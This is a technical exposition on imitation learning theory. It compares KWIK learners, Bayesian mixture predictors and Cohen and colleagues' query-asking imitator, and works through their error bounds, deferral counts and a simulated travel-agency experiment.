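Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, compare models by the probability each gave to the choices the person actually made, rather than by squared errors. This method works for any number of options.

Their learner starts by giving each of the K models a prior weight of 1/K. After each choice, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The learner's prediction is the mixture, the average of the models' predictions weighted by their current weights. With the 70% and 50% models, the mixture first gives A a probability of 0.6. This rises to 0.617 if the first choice is A and falls to 0.575 if it is B.

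The mixture's predictions quickly approach the true model's. The mixture gives every sequence of choices at least 1/K of the probability that the true model gives it, so the log ratio of the true model's probability to the mixture's is at most ln K. KL divergence adds up over successive steps, so the mixture's total KL divergence from the true model over a run of any length averages at most ln K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 models. By Pinsker's inequality, a prediction with a total variation error above 0.1 has a KL divergence above 0.02, so the mixture makes at most about 345 such predictions on average.

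The learner can't tell from this result which predictions are bad, because the error depends on the unknown true model. Lattimore and colleagues therefore give the learner a way to compute an upper limit on the error.

1. A model counts as plausible as long as the probability it gives to the observed choices has never fallen below δ times the mixture's probability for them. By Ville's inequality, which also justified the betting method for a single probability, the true model ever loses this status with probability at most δ.
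2. For the current input, the learner computes the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's prediction and that of each plausible model. The largest of these distances is ĥ.
3. If ĥ is at most ε², the learner commits to the mixture. Otherwise it defers.

While the true model is plausible, the mixture's squared Hellinger distance from it is at most ĥ. Total variation distance is at most Hellinger distance, so a committed prediction is within ε of the truth in total variation.

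In the example with two models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner defers until only one model is plausible. If the person picks A 70% of the time, the 50% model typically stops being plausible after about 45 choices. By then its posterior weight is about 2.5%, and the learner stops deferring and gives A a probability of 0.695.

The pairwise method would use all m observations even if the evidence were one-sided. Lattimore and colleagues expect their learner to need less data in practice because it discards models gradually as they become unlikely. For example, a model that gives B zero probability loses all its weight the first time the person picks B. Their learner's computation per step is also proportional to K, compared with K² for a simple version of the pairwise method.

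### Counting the Bayesian learner's deferrals

A wrong model can cause deferrals only while it is plausible. Lattimore and colleagues prove that its squared Hellinger distance from the true model, added up over the rounds before it loses plausibility, averages at most ln(K/δ). The mixture's own distance from the true model adds up to at most ln K on average. A slightly tighter version of their calculation combines these limits and shows that the total of ĥ over the whole run averages at most

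2(K − 1) ln(K/δ) + 2 ln K.

Each deferral accounts for more than ε² of this total, so the average number of deferrals is at most the total divided by ε². Lattimore and colleagues also give a high-probability bound of order (K/ε²) ln(K/δ), which matches the k-meteorologists bound in total variation.

The table gives limits for fully specified models at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The two columns for random choices aren't directly comparable, because the first gives a limit on deferrals that holds in a run with probability at least 95%, and the second gives a limit on the average number of deferrals.

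| Models | No noise | Pairwise tests | Bayesian learner, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 37,400 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 601,000 | 151,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 7.9 million | 2.0 million |

These are worst-case figures, and the learner may need far fewer observations when the rival models resemble one another. Lattimore and colleagues simulated 20,000 sequences of 100 fair coin flips, with 41 models whose probabilities of heads were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Their computable error bound holds at every step, yet it stayed close to the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single sample size. The results were almost identical with 21 models.

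Using Hellinger distance matters when an unlikely run of outcomes occurs. Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival model predicts heads every time. If the first four flips are heads, which happens about 6% of the time, the mixture gives tails a probability of 0.03. Its KL divergence from the fair coin is then about 1.09, while the squared Hellinger distance is 0.36. As the run of heads gets longer, the KL divergence grows without limit, but squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2. Lattimore and colleagues also construct a computable limit on KL divergence, but their bound on its total grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). They suspect a better analysis would remove most of this difference.

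### Observations after a prediction

Unlike a learner in the standard KWIK protocol, the Bayesian learner sees every outcome, even after it has committed to a prediction. This suits a weather forecaster, who finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast. But when an imitator commits to a prediction, it acts in the person's place, so the person makes no choice for it to observe. The imitator shouldn't treat its own action as evidence about the person, because it drew that action from its own prediction and would only reinforce what it already believed.

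An imitator can still use the same rule if it updates the weights only after deferrals. It decides whether to defer before seeing the person's choice, so observing only some choices does not bias the evidence towards any model. Ville's inequality still makes it unlikely that the true model's weight falls very low, and the limits on total distance apply to the rounds with observations. The bound on deferrals therefore still holds. Unlike the forecaster, however, the imitator gets no evidence after making a prediction, so its predictions stop improving in any situation where it no longer defers.

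### Why the count grows with K

The mixture's total error grows only with ln K, while the limit on deferrals grows at least in proportion to K. The difference comes from cases in which, at each step, a different model disagrees with all the others.

Suppose the travel agent has 1,023 clients, and an imitator has 1,024 models of how often she picks a starred restaurant. One model, the true one, gives a probability of 70% for every client. Each of the others gives 30% for a different client and 70% for the rest.

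For each new client, the mixture gives almost exactly 70%, because only about one model in a thousand gives a different probability. This prediction is accurate from the start, but the imitator can't verify that. If the agent did treat the client differently, committing to 70% would be an error of 0.4. The imitator must defer on each client until it can rule out that exception, and observations of one client don't help rule out exceptions for others. It therefore needs 1,023 separate tests. With δ = 0.05 divided among them, 125 observations are enough for each test, or about 128,000 in total.

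The count is much lower when each observation helps test many models at once. Suppose there are ten clients, and the 1,024 models cover every way of assigning 30% or 70% to each of them. For any given client, half the models assign 30% and half assign 70%, so each test eliminates about half of those that remain. Ten tests of 67 observations each are enough, for a total of 670. In this case the number of tests is log₂K.

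Lattimore and colleagues note that their worst case arises only when a single model differs from the mixture at each step. In their example, each model predicts a run of 1s followed by 0s, and the length of the run differs for each model. If the true model has the longest run, exactly one of the remaining models predicts a 0 at each step. For the same reason, Balsubramani describes the noise-free search for a function's single positive input as effectively brute force. With noise, the learner has to repeat each step of such a search until it has enough evidence.

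If the models start with unequal weights, the true model's prior weight w replaces 1/K, and the main term of the bound grows as 1/w. A learner that expects few exceptions can give the simplest model a weight of ½, and if that model is correct, the bound on deferrals can be far lower than with equal weights. But the learner has to set w in its rule without knowing which model is true. Lattimore and colleagues suggest choosing a small value and accepting more deferrals, or lowering it slowly during the run. Cohen and colleagues observe that errors tend to grow with ln(1/w) for Bayesian mixtures and with 1/w for methods that follow the single most probable model. They note that their own imitator resembles the second kind, since it acts on the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives.

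## From an accurate probability to an action

A KWIK learner outputs probabilities, which an imitator must turn into actions. The simplest method is to choose each action at random, with the probability the learner predicts for it.

### The simplest KWIK imitator

In each situation, the imitator consults a KWIK learner.

1. If the learner commits to a distribution, the imitator draws an action from it and takes that action.
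2. If the learner answers ⊥, the person chooses the action, and the learner records the choice.

For the 70/30 person and ε = 0.1, the person makes the first 185 choices. If they pick A 126 times, the imitator picks A with probability 0.68 from then on, and the person never has to choose in that situation again.

In the 2016 AI safety paper *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they named KWIK learning as a precedent. They considered methods that are right 95% of the time inadequate, because a single error could be very harmful. They also noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes and that the guarantees required realizability. Szita and Szepesvári's relaxed version could need exponentially many labels in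 the number of dimensions, even for linear functions.

Taylor and colleagues treated imitating people as a separate problem. They imagined a system that answers a series of questions as a particular person would, and asked how to train it with a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good. They knew of no research into which imitation tasks allow such guarantees.

The KWIK imitator guarantees "zero significant mistakes" for simple tasks, but when the person chooses at random, this guarantee applies to its probabilities, not its actions. If the person makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, a perfect imitator does too. With ε = 0.1, the imitator may make that mistake up to 11% of the time and still meet its guarantee.

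### How errors add up over many steps

If the person and the imitator face the same situation and their action distributions are within ε of each other in total variation, we can link their random draws so that they pick different actions with probability at most ε. Over T steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most Tε. They meet the same situations until they differ, so the argument also works when actions affect what happens next. Deferrals add no error, because the person makes those choices.

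The probability of any event over the T steps therefore changes by at most Tε when the imitator replaces the person. Keeping the total error to 0.1 over 100 steps requires each prediction to be within 0.001 of the true probability. This takes about 1.84 million observations per situation, by the coin formula with δ = 0.05.

Suppose the total error is 0.1, and a judge sees all 100 actions and has to say whether they came from the person or the imitator, with each equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible judge is right at most 55% of the time. Taylor and colleagues suggested training an imitator against a judge that is itself a learned system. They warned that a weak judge, such as one that can assess grammar but not content, would only train the imitator to produce grammatical answers.

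Small errors can greatly reduce performance. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks of T steps, each earning up to one point. An imitator with an average error of ε per step can lose up to T²ε points in expectation, because it departs from the person's course with probability up to Tε and can then lose up to T points. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is at most 10 points out of 100. In the paper's worst case, a single wrong action leads to a dead end where the imitator earns nothing more.

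Adding up KL divergence instead of total variation gives a much lower count. When p is near ½, a prediction that is off by ε has a KL divergence of about 2ε², so T predictions add up to about 2Tε². By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is therefore at most about ε√T. For 100 steps and a total error of 0.1, ε = 0.01 is enough, and the count falls to 18,445.

The person's randomness makes small errors in the imitator's probabilities hard to detect. Someone who picks A half the time averages 50 A's in 100 choices, with a standard deviation of 5, while an imitator that picks A 51% of the time averages 51. The total variation distance between the distributions of their 100 choices is about 0.08.

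If the learner's prediction is guaranteed only to be within ε of the true probability, the ε√T bound holds only for probabilities well away from 0 and 1. Suppose the person never picks B and the imitator picks it 1% of the time. Over 100 steps, the imitator picks B at least once with probability 0.63, so the total error is 0.63 instead of the 0.1 that ε√T would give.

The count of 18,445 still holds for every p if the learner collects that many observations and predicts the raw frequency. Errors do more harm when p is near 0 or 1, but frequencies are more accurate there, which makes up for it. The earlier limit on the KL divergence for one yes-or-no decision was ln(2/δ)/m. For 100 choices the limit is 100 times as large, and by Pinsker's inequality the total error is then at most 0.1 when m = 18,445.

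An adaptive learner can lose this advantage by stopping early. If the person picks A 99% of the time, Bernstein's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 977 observations. If the learner stops there, the KL calculation guarantees only that the total error over 100 steps is at most 0.43.

The table shows how many observations one situation needs for a total error of 0.1 at δ = 0.05.

| Steps | Adding total variation | Adding KL divergence |
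|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,445 | 1,845 |
| 100 | 1.84 million | 18,445 |
| 1,000 | 184 million | 184,444 |

With KL divergence, the count is always about 184 times the number of steps. If the person demonstrates the whole task each time, about 185 demonstrations are enough for a task of any length. But an imitator that stops learning and keeps acting forever will eventually become distinguishable from the person, unless its estimate is exactly right.

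### Learning from complete demonstrations

Recent theory finds the same independence from length in far more general settings. Foster and colleagues study a learner that receives n complete demonstrations in advance and cannot ask questions. From K candidate policies, it picks the one that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimizing the logarithmic loss. If one candidate is the demonstrator's own policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole demonstrations is at most

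2 ln(K/δ)/n.

This holds for stochastic demonstrators too. Total variation is at most Hellinger distance, so 200 ln(K/δ) demonstrations keep the total error within 0.1. With K = 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, that is 1,981 demonstrations. The formula does not include the number of steps, T, because each complete demonstration counts as one draw from a single distribution. But if the policies have a separate rule for each step, T still matters indirectly, because ln K grows in proportion to it.

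A KWIK learner with 1,000 models may have to defer millions of times, because it must verify each prediction before making it. The log-loss learner never defers. Its guarantee is an average over the situations that the person's own behaviour leads to, so it can be badly wrong in a rare situation without warning.

Randomness in the person's choices also makes it harder to match their performance. Foster and colleagues prove that, with n demonstrations, the loss in score shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the demonstrator is deterministic but, in general, only to 1/√n if the demonstrator is stochastic. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations at the faster rate and a hundred times as many at the slower one. The slower rate is unavoidable even when there are only two candidate policies and the learner may ask questions.

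The 1/√n term is proportional to the standard deviation that the demonstrator's random choices add to the score, so it is larger when those choices affect the score more. If the travel agent's clients are equally happy with a starred restaurant and an unstarred one, her random choice between them adds nothing to this term, and the faster rate applies again.

The experiments in the same paper support the result that loss does not depend on task length better than they support the results on random experts. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss. But the expert in the walking task always took the average of its action distribution, so it was deterministic.

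Later papers, including *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), report the same two rates. The first paper adds that log loss can fail when actions are continuous, even if the expert and the environment are deterministic. For a demonstrator outside the learner's policy class, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to a method whose guarantee weakens as the demonstrator's Hellinger distance from the class grows.

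All these results assume that the imitator works in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the imitator halt. The imitator learns from full demonstrations in one environment and from recordings of situations, without the actions, in a second environment. For deterministic policies, the imitator follows one policy that fits the data and halts as soon as any of a small set of rival policies would act differently.

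Stochastic policies need a different rule, because two of them can differ at every step by an amount too small to raise concern at any single step. Goel and colleagues therefore add up the Hellinger distance across steps and halt when the total exceeds a limit. For example, if one policy picks A 70% of the time and another picks it 69% of the time, their squared Hellinger distance is 0.00012 at each step, which adds up to 0.012 over 100 steps.

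Randomness increases the number of demonstrations needed here too. The parameter ε limits both unnecessary halts and lost performance. For deterministic policies, halving ε multiplies the demonstrations needed by about four. For stochastic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the minimum number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε³, even in tasks with a single step, so halving ε multiplies that minimum by eight.

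### Copying the commonest action

An imitator needs far less data if it only has to find the person's most frequent action and always take it. For the 70/30 person, it finds the right action if the observed frequency of A is above ½, so it can tolerate any error smaller than 0.2. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 0.2²) ≈ 37.4, so 38 observations are enough to find the right action with probability at least 95%. The imitator then always picks A, so its total variation distance from the person is 0.3.

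*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for experts who give noisy advice. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, which is 0.4 for the 70/30 person. The learner queries the expert only when its estimated margin is small enough that errors in its model could change which action it ranks as most likely. The number of queries grows as 1/margin². A person who picks A 51% of the time has a margin of 0.02, and the same Hoeffding calculation requires 14,979 observations.

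This aim makes sense when the variation consists of slips around one intended action, such as typing errors. Learning only from recorded demonstrations can then be extremely slow. Someone who slips on 10% of steps completes 100 steps without a slip about once in 38,000 attempts. If a single slip changes everything that follows, the recordings almost never show the situations an imitator would reach without slipping. Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner without access to the expert can need a number of demonstrations that grows as 2ᵀ, even when the margin is large at every step.

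Asking questions during the task solves the problem. Once an imitator knows the most common action at the first step, it can take that action, reach the second step without error, and ask there about the situation that matters. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* finds a similar gap when the demonstrator follows a good policy most of the time and a source of noise otherwise. If the noise is known, learning from recorded demonstrations requires exponentially many samples, but asking questions in the imitator's own situations requires only a number polynomial in T. The paper also reports an experiment in which language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7. When the expert's steps were wrong 20% of the time, the proposed method of asking did much better than learning from recordings.

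Copying the most common action is a poor choice when the variation has a purpose, as the travel agent's does. If she makes ten independent yes-or-no decisions, each with a 70/30 split, her most common combination occurs only 2.8% of the time. If an imitator always picks that combination, the total variation distance between its choices and hers is 0.97.

### Replaying a stored answer

An imitator that stores the person's first choice in a situation and always repeats it needs only one observation. For the 70/30 person, the stored choice is A with probability 0.7, so the imitator's action has exactly the right distribution when averaged over the possible stored choices. The first time the imitator acts alone, a judge who doesn't know the stored choice can't tell its action from the person's.

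The difference between the imitator and the person becomes visible on the second visit, when the imitator always repeats its first choice and the person does so 58% of the time. The total variation distance between their choices over the two visits is 0.42, and it approaches 1 as the number of visits grows. Like any learner that memorizes a single random choice, this imitator also violates the KWIK guarantee at ε = 0.1.

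Rajaraman and colleagues use a replaying policy in a proof. Their main algorithm draws actions according to the frequencies in the recorded demonstrations, and they show that replaying the first recorded action earns the same expected score. They then compare the replaying policy with an imaginary one that replays where it can and otherwise draws a fresh action from the expert. The imaginary policy earns exactly the expert's expected score, because the average is the same whether the expert draws an action now or drew it earlier. An imitator that can defer can carry out this policy by asking the person in each new situation.

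The proof treats the same state at two different times as two separate situations, so replay never repeats an answer within one run of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues get an average loss proportional to 1/n, up to a logarithm, for stochastic demonstrators, while Foster and colleagues prove that 1/√n is unavoidable. The rates differ because individual imitators may do better or worse than the person, and these differences largely cancel in the average but not in a guarantee for a particular imitator.

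Replay is therefore enough if each situation occurs only once and only the average over many separately trained imitators matters. If one imitator meets the same situation repeatedly, it can restore the variation by storing more choices and drawing one at random each time. An imitator that does this with 185 stored choices is the same as the KWIK imitator.

### Giving any acceptable answer

In many tasks, the person's distribution doesn't matter. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and a student needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see one correct answer to each question and must give a correct answer to each new question. The learner starts with K candidate rules for what counts as correct, one of which is right.

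Each rule begins with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees a demonstrated answer, deletes every rule that rejects it, and doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

With K rules, the learner makes at most log₂K mistakes (nine when K is 1,000), even though nobody tells it when an answer is wrong.

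- The total weight never rises. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, the rules that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated one. Deleting the former outweighs or balances doubling the latter.
- The correct rule always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. Since the total starts at K, this can happen at most log₂K times.

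This limit does not depend on the number of possible answers. Matching the distribution, however, can be impossible. Suppose every answer to every question is correct, and the learner knows this. It can then answer correctly without any demonstrations, but if there are unlimited different questions, it could not learn from any number of demonstrations how a particular person chooses among the answers to a new one.

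Maximizing likelihood can also fail at the easier goal. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and one rule accepts only 0 while the other accepts both. If the demonstrations are all 0s, both rules fit. A policy that answers 1 to every new question can have the maximum likelihood, because likelihood depends only on the questions in the demonstrations. The weighted learner answers 0, which both rules accept.

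Joshi and colleagues argue that correctness is usually the right goal for language models. They would rather have a model explain a disagreement among people than reproduce the proportions of some population's answers. This argument is strong for proofs and working code, but weaker when the candidate rules leave out something important about an action. For example, if the rules check only price and diet, an imitator of the travel agent could satisfy them and still send every client to the same restaurant every night.

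The table compares these imitators with the 70/30 person in a single situation, at δ = 0.05.

| Who chooses | Observations | Probability of A | Two visits agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | – | 70% | 58% |
| KWIK imitator, ε = 0.1 | 185 | 60% to 80% | 52% to 68% |
| Commonest action | 38 | 100% | 100% |
| One stored answer | 1 | 70% on average over stored answers | 100% |
| Any acceptable answer | depends on the rules | anything, if A and B are both acceptable | anything |

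### Why asking about every uncertain action may never end

A common rule in imitation learning is to ask the person whenever the predicted action is too uncertain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for a certain action and 0.69 for an even choice between two. The 70/30 person's choices have an entropy of 0.61, so an imitator that asks whenever entropy exceeds 0.5 will never stop asking, even if it has learned the split exactly.

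*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2020) gives the example of two teachers who prefer different actions, both good. An imitator that learns from both predicts an even mixture and may keep asking the teachers "indefinitely and unnecessarily".

The same rule can also stop too early, since the raw frequencies have zero entropy whenever the first few choices agree. A KWIK imitator avoids both errors because it defers when its estimate of the probabilities is uncertain, rather than when the action is hard to predict.

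Nguyen and Daumé tested several rules for deciding when an imitator should ask its teacher. In a small grid where every permitted move leads to the goal, the best imitator never asks, but one using a rule based on variation within each teacher's choices kept asking teachers who chose at random. In a harder task, following written directions through photographs of buildings, an imitator using the same rule asked on 30.5% of steps with a deterministic teacher and 38.9% with a random one.

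The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in large neural networks. Nguyen and Daumé estimated the model's own uncertainty by random sampling. This uncertainty should shrink during training, but when the teachers disagreed and there were too few samples, the estimate grew. It shrank only with about 50 samples or more, which took a lot of computation.

In their solution, the imitator asked the teacher only when it seemed unlikely to make enough progress towards the goal. In the building task, it asked on 27.8% of steps with the deterministic teacher and 29.6% with the random one, and it succeeded about as often with either. But the teacher has to report the distance to the goal, and the rule is designed to reach the goal rather than to match the teacher's distribution, so it suits imitators that need only an acceptable action.

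### Rare actions

Total variation weights all actions equally, however harmful they are. With ε = 0.1, an imitator's prediction can count as accurate even if, 10% of the time, the imitator takes an action that the person never takes.

Additive guarantees are especially weak for rare disasters. If the person causes a disaster in one of every million tasks, a total error of 0.1 allows the imitator to cause disasters 100,000 times as often. Reducing the total error to one in a million over 100 steps would require about 184 trillion observations per situation by the KL calculation.

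A person who has never been observed taking an action may still take it sometimes. An action with probability q is absent from m observations with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, which is about 5% when q is 3/m. After 185 observations without the action, the person might still take it up to 1.6% of the time, and after 18,445, up to 0.016%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million observations.

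The 3/m limit applies to one action named in advance. The total probability of all unseen actions, called the missing mass, can be larger. Rajaraman and colleagues use an inequality that limits its average to (4/9)N/m for N possible outcomes, which is about 4.6% for the travel agent's 1,024 combinations after 10,000 observations.

Raw frequencies avoid the worst errors that ε permits. An imitator that uses them never takes an action it hasn't seen the person take. Averaged over the possible samples of m choices, it takes each action exactly as often as the person does. Its average chance of taking a given action at least once in T visits to the situation is then no higher than the person's, because overestimates add less to that chance than underestimates remove. However, an imitator that sees a one-in-a-million action once among 185 choices will repeat it in about one of every 185 visits.

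Smoothing removes this protection. With ten options and 497 observations, the Laplace estimator gives each unseen option a probability of 1/507. Over 100 steps, the imitator takes a particular unseen option at least once with probability 0.18, even if the person never would. Softmax models have a similar problem. Both keep the KL divergence finite, but even when it is small, the imitator can occasionally do something the person never does.

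A useful limit on disasters has to be a ratio, such as a guarantee that the imitator takes no action more than twice as often as the person does. Cohen and colleagues' imitator achieves such a limit by deliberately underestimating the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, letting the person act instead.

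## A Bayesian imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues' imitator compares many models of the person to determine how far to underestimate the probability of each action. The more the credible models disagree, the more often it asks the person to choose.

### From weights to an action

Each model is a policy that gives a probability to every action after any history, and each starts with a prior weight. The set of models may be infinite, as long as they can be listed one by one. At every step the imitator does the following.

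1. It updates the posterior weights by the same rule as Lattimore and colleagues' learner, using only the choices that the person made.
2. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
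4. With the leftover probability, r, it asks. The person chooses the action, and this choice updates the weights.

The parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the imitator is. A smaller α lets less likely models into the top set, which lowers the minimum probabilities and makes the imitator ask more often. The top set contains at most 1/α models, because the model ranked nth has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

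Suppose the top set contains two models of a person who chooses between A and B.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The imitator picks A with probability 0.5, picks B with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.1. If the first model is right, A happens with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56. If the second is right, that probability is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55.

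### Acting on part of a prediction

With two models, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between their predictions, so it rises gradually as they disagree more. A KWIK learner instead switches from never asking to always asking at a threshold. Given the same two models and ε = 0.1, the noisy union algorithm predicts the midpoint, 55%, and never learns which model is right. With ε = 0.05, it asks every time until it can rule one out.

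Cohen and colleagues' imitator still needs evidence to drop a model, but it collects that evidence slowly because it asks on only some steps. Suppose the 50/50 and 60/40 models each start with weight ½, α is 0.01, and the person really chooses 60/40. The 50/50 model leaves the top set when its weight falls below 1%, typically after about 230 of the person's choices. At one question every ten steps, this takes about 2,300 steps. A learner that deferred every time would reach the same point after about 230 steps, with the person making every choice until then.

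The minimum rule matters most for rare actions. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 69%, 30% and 1%. A KWIK learner that acts on the midpoint of these probabilities takes C in one of every 200 steps, even if the person never would. The minimum for C is zero, so the imitator never takes C itself. It asks the person on 1% of steps, and C can happen only if the person then chooses it. The rule also makes useful rare actions less frequent. If the person really picks C 1% of the time, C happens in only one of every 10,000 steps until the imitator rules out the first model.

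### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the person's true policy some weight w above zero. That policy may be random and may depend on the entire history. The environment never has to restart, unlike in the theory of learning from repeated demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car.

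The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks. Let r_t be its probability of asking at step t. Over an infinite run, the sum of r_t³ is on average at most

L = (N/α³)(24/w + 12),

where N is the number of actions. A finite sum of cubes forces the questions to become rare but doesn't force them to end. If r_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. In general, the expected number of questions in T steps is at most L^(1/3) T^(2/3). A KWIK bound is stronger in this respect because it limits the total number of questions for runs of any length.

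The second theorem states that the true policy stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. The reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. For the two models above, this upper bound is 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

While the true policy is in the top set, no action's minimum probability can exceed the person's probability for that action. The amounts by which the minimums fall short of the person's probabilities, added over all actions, equal r_t. The third theorem uses this to show that the imitator's own probabilities converge to the person's. Given that the true policy always stays in the top set, the cubes of the total shortfall, summed over all time steps, come to at most L/(1 − α/w) on average.

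The last two theorems also need a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which is that neither the environment nor the person reacts to who chose an action. The condition would be violated, for example, if a client left the travel agency on learning that a program had picked the restaurant.

Under fairness, the fourth theorem compares whole courses of events. Given again that the true policy stays in the top set, the KL divergence over T steps, with the imitator's distribution first, is at most

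L^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Because the imitator's distribution is the first argument of the divergence, a finite divergence means that the imitator causes nothing that would be impossible with the person in charge. The average divergence per step tends to zero, but the total may keep growing, so the theorem does not guarantee a small total variation distance over a long run.

The fifth theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within T steps if the person makes every choice. With the imitator running, the probability that it happens while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

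T²L / [ln(T²L/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + T^(2/3)L^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

This tends to zero as p does, but only as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. In the two-model example, L is 120 million. Over 100 steps, the formula gives a limit below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰.

A simpler inequality in the proof is more useful for short runs. The imitator itself takes any given action with at most the probability that the person would. It also asks the person with probability r_t, and the person may then choose the same action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + r_t times what it would be with the person alone, which is at most double. Over T steps, the probability of any event can grow by a factor of at most 2ᵀ. In the two-model example, this bound is tighter than the theorem's for runs of up to about 360 million steps.

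If the person takes a harmful action with probability at most one in a million in every situation, the same inequality gives a much better bound. With the imitator running, the action has probability at most two in a million at each step, and so at most one in 5,000 over 100 steps. This holds from the first step, before the imitator has learned anything, as long as the true policy is in the top set. The factor of 2ᵀ is needed only for events that depend on unusual situations, because small changes in what the imitator does can add up and lead to situations the person would rarely have reached.

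### The travel agency test

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulation of their travel agent. The agent has three clients and makes four yes-or-no decisions about the restaurant for each request. For each client and decision, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits when the record of recommendations becomes more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits the first time a restaurant lacks one.

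The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. The imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled about 4% of requests. The 20 runs include 60 client relationships, so by the 3/m rule the result is compatible with losing up to about 5% of clients.

The imitator was cautious at step 1,000 of one run, by which time the agent had answered 44 requests from the second client. One combination of answers had a true probability of 22%, but the imitator used 11% because a model that gave the combination an 11% probability was still in the top set, even though that model had only about one four-millionth of the true model's weight. The posterior weights at that step imply that the imitator asked about 63% of this client's requests and handled the rest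 itself.

With equal prior weights, w is 1/531,441, and the probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. A set of separate coin learners can aim for the same confidence. The three possible probabilities are 1/3 apart, so an estimate within 1/6 of the truth identifies the right one. Dividing the failure probability among the 12 coins, Hoeffding's inequality requires

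18 ln(24/(5.3 × 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 400

observations of each. Every answer covers all four decisions for one client, so the three clients need about 1,200 questions, roughly two and a half times as many as the imitator asked.

Most of the saving comes from stopping when the evidence is clear. Each answer doubles or halves the odds between a probability of 1/3 and one of 2/3, and two thirds of the answers favour the right value. The odds must reach 10¹⁴, or about 2⁴⁶·⁵, for the wrong value to leave the top set, which takes about 140 answers on average. Three clients would therefore take about 420 answers, and somewhat more because the slowest of the four decisions determines when the disagreement ends, which is consistent with the observed 487. A sequential test that always deferred would make a similar saving over the fixed count.

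### Why the proven limit is so large

For this simulation, the first theorem's limit on the sum of r_t³ is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

There are 17 actions because the agent can also do nothing. The sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 for any imitator, and it averaged at most 487 in the experiment, so the theorem does not explain the result. The three factors of 1/α and the cube come from separate steps of the proof.

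1. The weighted average of the n heaviest models approaches the true policy. If the learner saw every choice, the squared errors of this average over the whole run would add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation.
2. A model in the top set contributes at least a share α to such an average, so its own error can be about 1/α times as large. Squaring gives 1/α².
3. The proof adds the squared errors of all the models that could be in the top set. There may be 1/α of them, which gives the third factor.
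4. The imitator sees the person's choice only when it asks. Each squared disagreement therefore counts only with probability r_t, and the limit applies to r_t × r_t².

Since α has to be smaller than w, these factors make L grow quickly as w shrinks. With α = δw, chosen so that the second theorem fails with probability at most δ, L grows as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

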